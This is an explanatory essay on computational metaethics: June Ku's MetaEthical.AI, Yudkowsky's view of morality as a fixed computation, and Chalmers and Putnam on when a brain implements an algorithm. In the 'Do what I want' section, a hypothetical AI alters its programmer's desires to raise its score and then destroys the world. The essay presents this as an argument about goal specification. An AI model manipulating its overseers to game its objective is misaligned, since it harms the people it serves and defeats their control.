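# Deriving values from the brain's decision algorithm: computational metaethics as a goal for AI

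## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Computational metaethics is an approach to choosing a goal for an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents write a procedure rather than a list of values. The procedure takes a description of human brains, works out how each person makes decisions and what standards they would use to revise their own values, and returns a goal for the AI to pursue. The most complete attempt is MetaEthical.AI, an open-source program by June Ku, who had a background in academic philosophy and programming. She introduced it in a 2019 post, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*.

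The project responds to an old worry in AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm warn that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for people to stop, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. Stating a goal by hand tends to go wrong because a very capable system may satisfy the words in a way nobody wanted. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile. A solar system covered in tiny smiley faces would fully satisfy its goal.

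Telling the AI to follow current human preferences is also problematic, because people disagree about values and few could state their own completely. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad add that humanity's moral record is poor enough that aligning an AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They grant that it is not obvious what else to align an AI with.

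Yudkowsky's answer was to point the AI at what a person wants but cannot state. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, then in a clear sense he wants box B. For harder cases, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts with knowledge of Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain state, then does "something complicated" and produces an account of what Fred would want. He left the complicated step unspecified, and one can read Ku's program as an attempt to specify it in full.

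### The working vocabulary

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend is an ethical question, while what "wrong" means here and whether any fact could settle the matter are metaethical questions. Most work on moral machines is about ethics. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong et al., 2025), for example, surveys the many techniques researchers use to try to get machines to make ethical decisions. Ku prefers to work on metaethics because human values are so intricate that a list of principles with one item missing could lead to very bad outcomes.

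Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or a mental state mean what it does. If a pattern of activity in someone's brain is the belief that there is milk in the fridge, a metasemantic theory has to explain why the pattern is about milk and not white liquids in general. Reading values out of brains requires such a theory because nothing written on the neurons identifies what their activity represents.

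A utility function ranks or scores outcomes. For example, it might score tea at 2, coffee at 1 and no drink at 0. A decision algorithm is a formal procedure that turns inputs into choices, using belief-like parts and preference-like parts such as a utility function. If dark clouds raise a walker's degree of belief in rain to 0.8, and the walker ranks staying dry above travelling light, the output is to take an umbrella. Ku's decision algorithms also contain higher-order utility functions, which rank ways of valuing or deciding. For instance, the walker might prefer to care less about getting wet.

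A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others, which lets us work out what an intervention would do. For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm, so the needle predicts the storm. But no rule in the model makes the storm depend on the needle, so pushing the needle by hand would not change the weather. Ku takes this idea directly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

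The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Ku needs a measure like this because she wants an account of a person's mind to be far shorter than a full list of what their brain does in every circumstance.

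### The stages

Ku released an outline of the computation with *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. The computation has six main steps.

1. The program receives a causal model of the world and a causal model of each adult human brain in it.
2. For each brain it selects the decision algorithm that mirrors the brain's causal processes, compresses its behaviour well and makes the person come out as coherent and rational as possible.
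3. It interprets the contents of that algorithm, starting from sense data that refer only to their own occurrence and building every other meaning from logical and causal combinations of them.
4. It identifies the person's higher-order utility functions, which are the standards they use when they decide what to value or how to decide.
5. It simulates all the possible future courses of the person, which Ku calls continuations, and combines the values found in them, giving more weight to likely continuations that satisfy those standards without unrelated changes of value.
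6. It restates each person's resulting "rational utility function" in terms of events in the world and merges them all with a social welfare function, a rule that turns several utility functions into one ranking.

Suppose Ana eats pork, dislikes the thought of animals in pain, and believes she should give up any preference she keeps only by not thinking about it. At the second step, the program finds states in her brain that behave like degrees of belief and preferences. At the third, it works out that one cluster of those states is about pigs, and at the fourth, it finds her rule about unexamined preferences. It then simulates ways Ana could change. In some simulations, she thinks the matter through and keeps or gives up her taste for pork according to her own rule, and these count heavily. In others, she stops caring about animals because of a head injury or bad company, and these count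 for little because her standards didn't produce the change. Finally, the program combines the weighted result with everyone else's.

Ku describes her research as officially metaethical. She tells the AI how to identify a person's higher-order utility functions but stays neutral on what those functions are in actual humans, so the program contains no verdict on whether Ana should give up pork. Unofficially, she guesses that the functions amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted their principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

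Each step takes the previous one's output as its input, so a mistake at step two, where the program determines what counts as a belief and what counts as a preference, would corrupt everything after it. But the design is modular. In the discussion under the 2019 post, Ku called it a scaffold and suggested that a critic who rejects one component could substitute a different philosophical theory. The best way to judge the whole is therefore to assess each stage separately.

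### Two idealizations and some further assumptions

Ku begins by stating two idealizations. She assumes that computation is unlimited and that the program starts with a complete low-level causal model of the world, including adult human brains.

With unlimited computation, the program can examine a brain's responses to all possible inputs to determine which algorithm the brain runs and what its owner would come to value. No physical machine could do this. Even 300 inputs, each either on or off, have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A brain has many more than 300 inputs, since a single human retina has over a hundred million light-sensitive cells.

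The complete causal model supplies the program with everything that neuroscience and physics would otherwise have to discover. Ku has tended to imagine an oracle that has such a model, but she thinks whole brain emulations would probably work too. These are simulations detailed enough to respond as particular brains would.

Ku does not expect a real AI to work under these conditions. Replying to comments on her 2021 presentation, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, she said that a scaled-down system would use heuristics and ordinary data about humans to make its best guess. The formal definition is meant to give the AI an accurate concept of what it is guessing at. At least one reader of the original post thought the assumptions made the approach unworkable in practice, though it might still serve as a model of the ideal.

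That reader's comparison came from Ku herself, who had summarised the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is the idealised agent Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). It considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those that shorter programs generate, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. Neither the agent nor the measure is computable.

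"Friendliness" is Yudkowsky's word for the objective of an AI that is good for humanity. Hutter had described precisely what a perfectly intelligent agent would do with a reward signal, and Ku wanted to describe just as precisely what a perfectly friendly agent would aim at. The two projects are complementary because Hutter's agent, AIXI, gets its reward from outside. Hutter explains that humans will eventually be the environment the agent deals with, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", but he has no theory of what people should dictate.

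A later paper on AIXI, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), extends the agent from rewards to a broad class of utility functions, partly because AI alignment may call for one that users can specify. It leaves open which utility function they should specify, and MetaEthical.AI offers a candidate.

The proposal also rests on assumptions that faster computers and better brain scans would not help satisfy. In the first version, Ku takes as given the world model's ontology, the set of things and categories into which the model divides the world, and leaves it to an oracle or to the AI's own learning. The program also takes only adult human brains as input, so children and animals matter to the final goal only to the extent that adults turn out to care about them.

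Ku takes a functionalist view of the mind, in which a physical state counts as a belief or a desire when it plays the right role in the brain's workings. She also mostly rejects norms that bind all possible agents, although she expects a good deal of overlap among humans because of their shared evolutionary history. If some moral facts hold regardless of anyone's standards, the program could run flawlessly and still miss them.

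One commenter on the talk raised a worry of this sort. The commenter was not very convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions and liked a rival scheme, Paul Christiano's 2012 formalisation of "indirect normativity", for being more agnostic about metaethics. The worry is serious because approximation can, in principle, make up for limited computing power but not for aiming at the wrong target. Ku replied that the risk should be addressed at a still higher level, for instance by using a theory of meaning to check whether the concept people express with "ought" matches the metaethical theory in the program.

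### How the project developed

The idea developed in a small online community concerned with the long-term risks of AI. After the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on moral philosophy in the summer of 2008. The closest to Ku's work, *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008), proposed that "right" refers to a fixed question that people embody but cannot write out.

Before Ku published on the subject, contributors to the same forums had also sketched a similar research programme. One contributor suggested using cognitive neuroscience to work out human values and human metaethical thought, automating the metaethical thought and applying it to the values, then giving the resulting ideal to an AI as its goal. A sceptic objected that most people's metaethical beliefs are badly confused, and saw no case for building an AI's goals out of them. The contributor replied that the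 target was the innate cognitive architecture people use in such thinking, whatever their opinions about it. This is close to Ku's position that the standards that matter are the ones a person's brain implicitly applies. The contributor gave no method for finding those standards, though, and another participant asked for a write-up of the concrete tasks.

Ku was interested in metaethics before she read about AI safety. She writes that the literature gave her a sense of urgency and a new requirement, to solve the philosophical problems precisely enough for a computer to understand the answers. Her first release in 2019 was mostly code in setlX, a little-known language close to set theory, with philosophical comments between the procedures. A more readable version followed within months. The outline for her session with a Berkeley working group on AI and philosophy on 4 December 2019 was about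 4,800 words of structured English.

According to the discussion of that outline, Ku changed her mind about the fifth step. She had previously tried to extract a person's standards from the brain and operate on them directly. She came to think that the brain is too messy for this, and that one can only simulate many continuations and aggregate them.

In April 2021 Ku posted the talk, which focused more on the intuitions behind the project and less on technical detail. She was still defending the theory in comments that December. There seems to have been no public release since. A July 2026 copy of her forum page shows no newer version of MetaEthical.AI, only a post on a different subject, a theoretical framework for finding a model's concepts "by their shape".

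## Morality as a fixed computation

Ku's program looks for a person's standards in the workings of their brain, whatever the person believes about those standards. Yudkowsky made the best-known philosophical case for looking there in his 2008 posts. The philosopher Toby Ord had tried to summarize Yudkowsky's position as the claim that "I should X" means I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky replied that this was not his view and began his explanation with an AI whose principle of action is "Do what I want".

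### Why "Do what I want" goes wrong

Suppose the programmers come close to what they intended, and the AI's utility function scores four situations like this:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly wants X | 20 units of X | +20 |
| Strongly wants Y | 20 units of X | 0 |
| Weakly wants X | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Strongly wants Y | 30 units of Y | +60 |

Suppose an AI is told to do what its programmer wants, and it gets one point for each unit of a thing the programmer weakly wants, two if the programmer strongly wants it, and none if the programmer wants something else. The score depends on the programmer's mind as well as on the rest of the world, and the AI can change both, so this rule can fail even though it looks like a reasonable version of the instruction. If the programmer weakly wants X, which is scarce, the AI gets one point for each unit of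 X. If the AI makes the programmer strongly want iron atoms, which are stable and easy to create, it gets two points for each atom. So it alters the programmer and then produces as much iron as it can, which destroys the world.

Yudkowsky considered three repairs. If the programmers cap the score, the AI still does better by giving them a want it is almost certain to satisfy. If they forbid the AI to change them, it can't talk to them, since talking to people changes them. If they forbid only certain kinds of change, it has a reason to search for kinds they forgot to forbid.

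He concluded that nobody can patch such a design, which seems too strong. A later commenter proposed defining the programmer's wants as they were before the AI started running, so that the AI would gain nothing by tampering with them. But this would also lock in any mistakes in those wants, and Yudkowsky wanted a target that leaves room for people to discover that they were wrong.

He argued that people don't judge the future as this AI does, or they would be eager for someone to make them strongly want something easy to get. One commenter doubted this because ascetics try to want less, and many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people change what they want as a means to something else, without changing their ultimate ends. That seems true of people who would take the pill, though perhaps not of every ascetic.

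### The two calculators and Ord's summary

Yudkowsky illustrated the AI's mistake with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3" on an ordinary calculator, it is meant to compute the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The answer is 5, so if the display shows 6, the calculator has made an error. The other calculator is meant to compute the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses '2', '+' and '3'?" Whatever it displays is correct, even 6 or 4,000, so it has nothing to work out.

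The "Do what I want" AI treats its programmer as the second kind of calculator, because whatever the programmer ends up wanting becomes the right thing to provide. Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the ordinary calculator. He holds that "right" names a fixed question, or a fixed framework for asking questions. The question concerns how to keep one's friends and one's people from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, how to get more control over one's life, what the funniest jokes are, and about a thousand other things.

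People embody this question without being able to state it. Yudkowsky imagines a calculator that is clever enough to build an AI but has no insight into its own transistors, so it can't print out the question it keeps trying to answer. The AI has to find the question by examining the transistors. Telling the AI to give whatever answer the calculator gives would not work, because that instruction fits the other calculator. Ku's program is meant to do the same job with neurons.

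Yudkowsky objects that Ord's summary makes rightness a fact about what I would attempt. He thinks an act is right because of what it does for people, and that my informed decisions are at best evidence about this.

Ord pressed Yudkowsky with a simple case. Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would bring her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no argument would move her after that. Ord asked whether Mary's question about what she should do concerns her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that it includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. In his view, "should" ordinarily refers to the result of extrapolating the two together, which in Mary's case may well be everyone's pleasure. Ord reaches the same conclusion in his summary, so their positions are closer than Yudkowsky's first reaction suggested.

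They still differ over what can be assumed in calling someone "fully informed". Yudkowsky approves of learning a new fact and disapproves of someone giving him a drug, though either might change his values. If Ord's definition counts only "relevant" arguments, it already assumes a distinction between approved and unapproved influences, and drawing that distinction is a moral judgment. To program an ideal observer, someone has to specify what the observer hears and in what order. In a 2012 thread about the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Morality as Fixed Computation*, a reader raised a harder version of Mary's case, in which she responds to the arguments only because of a bug in her brain and is otherwise content to be selfish. Yudkowsky's answers to Ord don't settle whether the bug is part of her question.

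The positions also differ over what happens when desires change. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, explained this more clearly than Yudkowsky had. He separates what a word refers to from whatever makes the word refer to it. As he reads Yudkowsky, our idealized desires determine what "right" refers to, but it refers to the content of those desires, such as people being safe, and not to the fact that we desire it. Similarly, the length of a metal bar in Paris once defined the metre. If the bar had been longer, mountains would have been just as tall, but people would have used "metre" for a different length. In the same way, if someone gave us all the desires of a serial killer, murder would still be wrong, although we might start using "right" for something else. By the definition in Ord's summary, however, a fully informed person with a killer's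 desires should attempt to kill, because that is what they would do.

### What "computation" is meant to explain

The word "computation" didn't help readers as much as Yudkowsky had hoped, and he suspected that some of them were thinking of Microsoft Word. On 12 August he offered "abstracted idealized dynamic" instead, meaning a process considered apart from both the physical things that carry it out and any mistakes they make. He thought this idea explained several familiar features of moral thinking.

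People can reach moral conclusions without observing anything new. Someone might see a slave being whipped and at first find nothing wrong, then go home, imagine being in the slave's place, and conclude that slavery is wrong. Arithmetic works like this too. If you count 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle and 103 along the other, you can later work out, without looking again, that there are 1,957 pebbles. You already had all the information you needed, but you still had to calculate the answer.

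Separate people also sometimes reach the same moral answer after starting out uncertain. Even without knowing the answer, we can predict that two calculators with the same circuit diagram will agree, because they perform the same computation. Yudkowsky thinks people agree on moral questions more often than they would by chance, and he explains this by a similar process running in different heads. He concedes that this likeness doesn't prove that morality resembles multiplication in other ways. Moral agreement is also fairly weak evidence for a shared process, since people who grow up together could agree because they learned the same opinions.

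We can call a result an error only by comparing it with an idealized process. Suppose someone uses a calculator to multiply 19 by 103, and a cosmic ray strikes a transistor, so the calculator shows 1959 instead of 1957. Every part still obeys the laws of physics, and no single particle can make an error. We call the answer wrong because the calculator departed from the multiplication we had in mind. Likewise, a person who regrets something they did as a teenager can say that they judged wrongly then, and mean more than that their opinion has changed.

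To illustrate disagreement, Yudkowsky imagines Bob and Sally arguing about a process they call "Enamuh" ("humane" backwards). Bob thinks its output is to cut the blue wire on a bomb, and Sally thinks it is to cut the brown one. One of them may have misapplied the rules of Enamuh or be wrong about the wiring. They may also mean different processes by the same word, in which case they only appear to disagree. If the two processes differ so slightly that both would pick the same wire, Bob and Sally can safely ignore the difference.

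Chappell doubted that this leaves room for real moral disagreement. If Bob says abortion is wrong, meaning that his own norms prohibit it, and they do, then Sally has nothing to dispute. Yudkowsky answered in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob has no direct access to the conclusions his own morality would lead to. Similarly, someone can know the full description of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) and still be wrong about its output. One such machine, with six states and two symbols, can be described aloud in ten seconds but writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it halts.

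Bob could be mistaken in several ways. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or his general rules about persons may rest on confusion about consciousness. He may not notice that his religious upbringing still sways him, even though he has decided it shouldn't count. Or he may think that God's word determines moral truth, and so add rules to his morality that he would drop if he knew more.

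Sally and Bob disagree if they share enough of a framework that one of them must be mistaken about its output. Each assumes that most humans would come to agree with them, given the same facts and arguments. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer share no such framework, so they act differently but have nothing to disagree about. Yudkowsky advises against treating other people as if they shared no framework with us. Even a psychopath shares our framework if they would choose, when fully informed, to take a pill that made them care about others.

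### How a fixed computation can revise itself

A fixed computation can still allow for moral progress, because its starting point can include rules for changing its own rules. For example, a program might begin with the number 2, the rule "add 3", and an instruction to replace the current rule with "double" on reaching a multiple of 5. The program goes from 2 to 5, changes its rule, and continues to 10, 20 and 40. The starting state determined every step, including the change of rule. If someone intervenes at 5 and changes the rule to "subtract 1", the program outputs 4, which its starting state would not have produced.

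In his exchange with Ord, Yudkowsky described a person's question as "an initial state that includes the specification of how it changes". On this account, a change that follows from something in this state is moral progress. A hostile AI that reprograms the person's brain harms them, and from then on something other than "should" directs their actions. Ord asked whether two good changes could add up to a bad one. A person might approve of a change to their values and, once changed, approve of another, even though they would have rejected the final values at the start. Yudkowsky called this progress too, and noted that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization.

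To avoid circularity, his account can't define a person's extrapolated values in terms of those same extrapolated values. A program with that definition would either run forever or could output anything, which was the problem with the second calculator. The starting state has to contain a definite method of revision, even if the method is imperfect and would later improve itself. In Ku's design, the higher-order utility functions provide this method.

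In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky argues that we have to begin with what our brains would recognise as right, though we may later find grounds within ourselves for criticising it. He recalls that when he was younger he thought he knew nothing about morality and hoped that a superintelligence would discover it. He came to think this made no sense. If someone has no idea what is right and no idea how to find out, the word "right" has no more content for them than a made-up word, and they can't say which program would compute it.

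A commenter objected that this starting point is arbitrary, since we happen to find some intuitions in our DNA and might as easily have found the words "Thou shalt murder" on a stone tablet. Yudkowsky's argument shows that we need a starting point, but it shows that ours is better than another only by standards we already hold.

### Stubborn error and mere preference

Replying to Yudkowsky's post, Chappell pointed out that some people are irrational in ways no argument could correct. Suppose Bob insists that abortion is wrong, even though this conflicts with other claims he makes, and only brain surgery would change his mind. Chappell would say that Bob is mistaken but can't recognise it. But if a person's morality is whatever they would believe after hearing all the facts and arguments, then Bob's belief that abortion is wrong is part of his morality, and he is computing it correctly.

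Yudkowsky can answer part of this. He told another commenter that extrapolating a morality should mean something more robust than asking what a superintelligence could talk a person into. The religious upbringing in his example shows how this might work. If Bob's standards tell him to discount that influence, his conclusion is mistaken by those standards, even if he never notices the influence and no one can convince him of it. This reply does not cover the case where Bob's standards endorse the stubbornness itself. Yudkowsky mentions fundamentalists who value never changing their values. He would still insist that responsiveness to factual arguments is always valid, but admits that this is his own moral judgment.

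Another critic thought the theory had only described a special kind of preference. The critic suggested that a judgment is moral if it stays the same when we imagine that the person acting has different values. Most of us disapprove of a murder whether or not the murderer approves of it, while our opinion of someone's choice of dinner depends on their tastes. But moral judgments are still preferences on this view. Similarly, a program that counts upwards by adding one will output all the primes, and we may have good reasons to single them out, but the program has no special machinery for producing them.

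Yudkowsky later answered a similar challenge by saying that people's preferences are about things like fairness, not about their own preferences. If someone offers Gary a pill that would change his preferences, he will refuse it, because the pill won't change what is right. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that, for Gary, rightness means getting what he wants. But the critic can accept it and still ask what, other than Gary's preferences, made him call fairness right rather than paperclips.

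### Pigliucci on logic and biology

According to the metaethics entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the posts, Yudkowsky worried that he had failed to convey his central point and approached the subject again from a different angle. In one of the later essays, he asks what is fair when three people find a pie at the same moment in unclaimed territory and one of them wants all of it. He answers that fairness here is the mathematical procedure of dividing the pie into equal parts. He adds that no change to the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies. He infers that rightness is a logical matter rather than a physical one, and that moral judgment is logic "all the way down".

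The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed about the pie and the babies but rejected the conclusion. He argued that logic needs axioms, that neither logic nor physics makes life and consciousness better than paperclips, and that Yudkowsky had simply assumed they are. He thinks the missing premises come from biology, particularly the needs of conscious social animals like us.

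Ian Pollock replied in the comments that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci thought. He argued that biology explains why humans care about the logical structure called morality rather than one that ranks worlds by their paperclips. Pigliucci couldn't see how Yudkowsky could coherently say this after claiming that morality was logic all the way down. Pollock's reading fits the 2008 posts better. Yudkowsky had told Ord that evolution and cultural history caused people to ask the question they do, and he treated this as separate from how to justify an answer. Pigliucci is right, however, to object to the claim that morality is logic all the way down, because logic alone can't determine which starting point to reason from.

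Pigliucci also objected to talk of algorithms, arguing that they have even less hope in moral philosophy than in number theory, where no computer program can produce all and only the truths. But that result limits what a program can list. A question in arithmetic can have a definite answer that a given program never reaches, and a moral question might too. Pollock overstated the opposite case when he said that any mapping from states of the world to evaluations must be expressible as an algorithm. A table can store a finite number of evaluations, but there are functions over infinitely many inputs that no algorithm can compute.

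### Whether the view is relativist

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised the charge of relativism almost immediately. Allan Crossman defined relativism as the position that there is no universal standard for judging whether an ethical claim is true, and thought Yudkowsky's view was close to it. It may be an objective fact that an action satisfies a particular person's concerns, but nothing outside those concerns makes them more correct than someone else's. Another commenter, Roko, agreed and gave "moral anti-realism" as the more technical name. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that he was willing to call a paperclip maximizer an abomination, whereas a relativist would refuse to judge anything so alien. That distinguishes the view from a relativism that forbids judging outsiders, but Crossman's definition includes no such ban.

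Yudkowsky has called his metaethics real and objective but not universal. In one of his stories, humans meet an alien species that eats its children and whose word for "good" translates as "to eat children". Under his theory, the humans are correct to call this wrong, and the aliens need not be mistaken when they apply their own word to it, because that word refers to a different question.

The view is therefore relativist in Crossman's sense, though it doesn't make each person's opinions true for that person. It is realist if realism requires only that some moral claims are true and that believing something right doesn't make it so, but not if realism also requires standards that every fully reasonable agent would share, which Chappell considers essential to the concept of morality. Yudkowsky has said that the closest position he found in academic philosophy was "moral functionalism", which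 explains moral words by the role they play in our shared moral thinking. Ku's view could be labelled in much the same ways, since her program evaluates each person by that person's own standards.

How much this relativism matters in practice depends on how similar human starting points are. Yudkowsky expects them to be similar enough that people in most arguments are discussing the same thing. One commenter asked what evidence there was that human moral differences come mostly from missing information, poor reasoning or damage, rather than from people carrying out different computations. Yudkowsky told Ord that moral argument isn't guaranteed to lead one person, or everyone, to a single set of values. A later critic argued that if a typical person's morality turned out to be incoherent when extrapolated, "right" would refer to nothing on this theory, although the word would surely still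 mean something.

### Which computation a brain embodies

Yudkowsky assumes throughout that there is a fact about which question a brain embodies. One commenter asked what that fact could be if Bob and Sally gave different answers about Enamuh. They could mean the same process and one of them has miscalculated, or they could mean different processes and both have calculated correctly.

A reader suggested that each of them means the computation their brain performs when they try to figure out what they should do. The commenter replied that this only raises the question of which computation that is, since the physical facts about a brain may fit many computations, depending on how one abstracts and idealizes. Another participant thought this was a practical problem and not a flaw in the theory, because physical facts always allow several models, and people can build bridges that stand without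 a perfect model of the universe.

The bridge comparison doesn't answer the objection. An engineer with an imperfect model is ignorant of some facts about the bridge, while the commenter suspects that in the brain's case there may be no further fact to know. The calculator examples make this difference easy to overlook because people build calculators to multiply, so when one shows 1959 we can compare it with what its makers intended. Nobody designed the human brain to answer a moral question, so we have no such intention to compare its answers with.

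Another commenter pointed out that we can check a calculator by counting pebbles, whereas on moral questions we can only consult other people, who may share our faults. If nine calculators in ten added ten to every product and showed 1967 instead of 1957, someone without pebbles would have no way to tell that they were wrong. Yudkowsky can reply that the standard is the idealized process, not the majority, but this reply works only if there is a fact about which idealized process our brains are carrying out. Ku tries to establish that fact by giving formal conditions for when a physical system runs a given algorithm, and rules for choosing among the algorithms that meet them.

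## When a brain counts as running a decision algorithm

Ku's program has to connect a physical description of a person, in terms of only cells and signals, with a description of the same person as a decision algorithm with beliefs and preferences. She takes her account of this connection from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he holds that a system implements a computation when the causes and effects inside it follow the same pattern as the computation's steps.

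### The implementation condition

The program receives each brain as a causal Markov model, which is roughly a set of possible brain states and a rule, called the causal transition function, that determines which state follows each one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and any new input, so anything the brain remembers must be encoded in its present state.

The program looks for a decision algorithm, which *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes as a tuple, or ordered list of components. Going by Ku's posts, the components must cover degrees of belief, the person's causal models, a utility function over outcomes, higher-order utility functions, and outputs. Some outputs are decisions about what to do, and others are about what to value or how to decide. The algorithm also needs its own transition rule for moving from one decision state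 to the next.

A function f, the implementation function, translates brain states into decision states. Ku requires two routes to give the same result. If we let the brain take a step and then translate, we must end up where we would if we translated first and then let the algorithm take a step. Writing B for the brain's transition rule and D for the algorithm's, the condition is

f(B(s)) = D(f(s)) for every brain state s.

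We can check this on a device with two registers, P and Q, each on (1) or off (0). At every tick, P keeps its value and Q copies P. Suppose f maps P to "believes it is raining" and Q to "takes umbrella". Suppose also that the algorithm's rule is to keep the belief, and to take an umbrella if and only if one believed it was raining.

| P, Q now | Read as | P, Q next | Step the device, then read | Read, then step the algorithm |
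|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no rain, no umbrella | 0, 0 | no rain, no umbrella | no rain, no umbrella |
| 0, 1 | no rain, umbrella | 0, 0 | no rain, no umbrella | no rain, no umbrella |
| 1, 0 | rain, no umbrella | 1, 1 | rain, umbrella | rain, umbrella |
| 1, 1 | rain, umbrella | 1, 1 | rain, umbrella | rain, umbrella |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the device implements the algorithm under this reading. If we swap the labels, so that Q is the belief and P is the umbrella, the condition fails. Under these labels, P on and Q off means that the device has an umbrella but doesn't believe it is raining. The algorithm's next step is to drop the umbrella and remain without the belief. The device instead leaves P on and turns Q on, which means keeping the umbrella and acquiring the belief.

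So the condition excludes some readings, but not every bad one. Suppose we reverse the meanings instead, so that P *off* means believing in rain and Q *off* means taking an umbrella. This reading also meets the condition, because Q still copies P when on and off are swapped for both. To reject it, we would need another fact, for example that a motor opens the umbrella when Q is on.

In a real device, f also has to group physical states together. For example, it might count any voltage above 2.5 as "on". The condition then requires every state in a group to lead to the same next group. A register that drifted from 2.6 volts to 2.4 before Q copied it would violate this. With a brain, f has to put an enormous number of arrangements of neurons into each group, and most of the trouble with the condition comes from how freely f can group them.

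### Rocks, clocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows each. Chalmers sets out the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because signals from natural clocks in its surroundings keep altering it. We can label its states in the seven successive minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as s1 to s7. To match an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, we define a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. John Searle reached a similar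 conclusion in less detail in 1990, claiming that under the right interpretation his wall runs the word processor WordStar.

The rock argument matters to Ku, even though she would never run her program on a rock, because it also applies to brains. If f can group states this freely, then Ana's brain runs one algorithm on which she cares about pigs and another on which she wants them to suffer, and nothing in her brain makes either algorithm hers.

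Chalmers objects that Putnam only shows what the rock did on one occasion, whereas implementing an automaton requires "strong conditionals", which specify what the system would do whenever it was in a given state. Had a truck driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone from a into some state that is neither a nor b. Putnam does argue that a determines b, but he uses information about the rock's surroundings during the later minute, and Chalmers points out that this assumes part of what Putnam needs to show. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" isn't a real physical state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

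Putnam also ignores states that the automaton doesn't enter during the run. If the automaton's rules include a transition from C to D, a rock that implements the automaton must have a state for C that would lead to its state for D, even if the rock never enters C. At best, Putnam has matched the rock to a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states in a single run.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending only the weaker claim that every open system implements an automaton's trace over a finite period. Tim Maudlin had earlier raised a related doubt about whether untaken transitions can matter to consciousness. Cutting a connection in a currently idle part of a system changes what the system would do, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the system is experiencing. These questions are serious for anyone who thinks that running the right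 program is enough for consciousness, but they matter less to Ku, who wants to know what a person would come to value after reflection they haven't yet done. She can't learn that from a trace, so she needs the strong conditionals whether or not consciousness requires them.

### Why strong conditionals are not enough

Chalmers then shows that a slightly weaker version of Putnam's result holds despite his own objections. An object implements every automaton without inputs, and satisfies the strong conditionals for each, if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whichever position someone sets it. A watch with an adjustable bezel has both.

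For the umbrella algorithm, when the dial is at position 1, we can read the clock's first state as "rain, no umbrella" and all its later states as "rain, umbrella". When the dial is at position 2, we can read the first state as "no rain, umbrella" and all the later ones as "no rain, no umbrella". This mapping covers all four decision states, and the watch would move from each to the correct next state. It therefore meets the same condition as the two registers did.

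Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor. Suppose we connect a rain sensor to the umbrella device, so that P takes the sensor's value at each tick. The watch no longer counts as running the device's algorithm, because it moves to the same next state whether the sensor reads wet or dry, and one state can't stand for both "rain" and "no rain".

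Adding inputs makes the trick harder but still possible. A system that records all its inputs is in a different state after every possible history, so f can assign each history whatever decision state the algorithm would have reached by then. Suppose the umbrella algorithm starts with no belief in rain and no umbrella. We can read a tape marked "dry, wet" as "rain, no umbrella", and a tape marked "dry, wet, wet" as "rain, umbrella". Chalmers shows that any system with a record like this and a dial implements every automaton that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, a machine that always outputs zero, with a tape and a dial attached, counts as running an algorithm that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

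This would be a serious problem for Ku's project, because if everyone who behaves alike runs the same algorithms, we learn nothing more from looking inside the brain than from watching behaviour. Choosing the simplest automaton that fits would not help either. By a standard theorem, any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler one, so this rule would give the same answer for two people who acted alike for different reasons.

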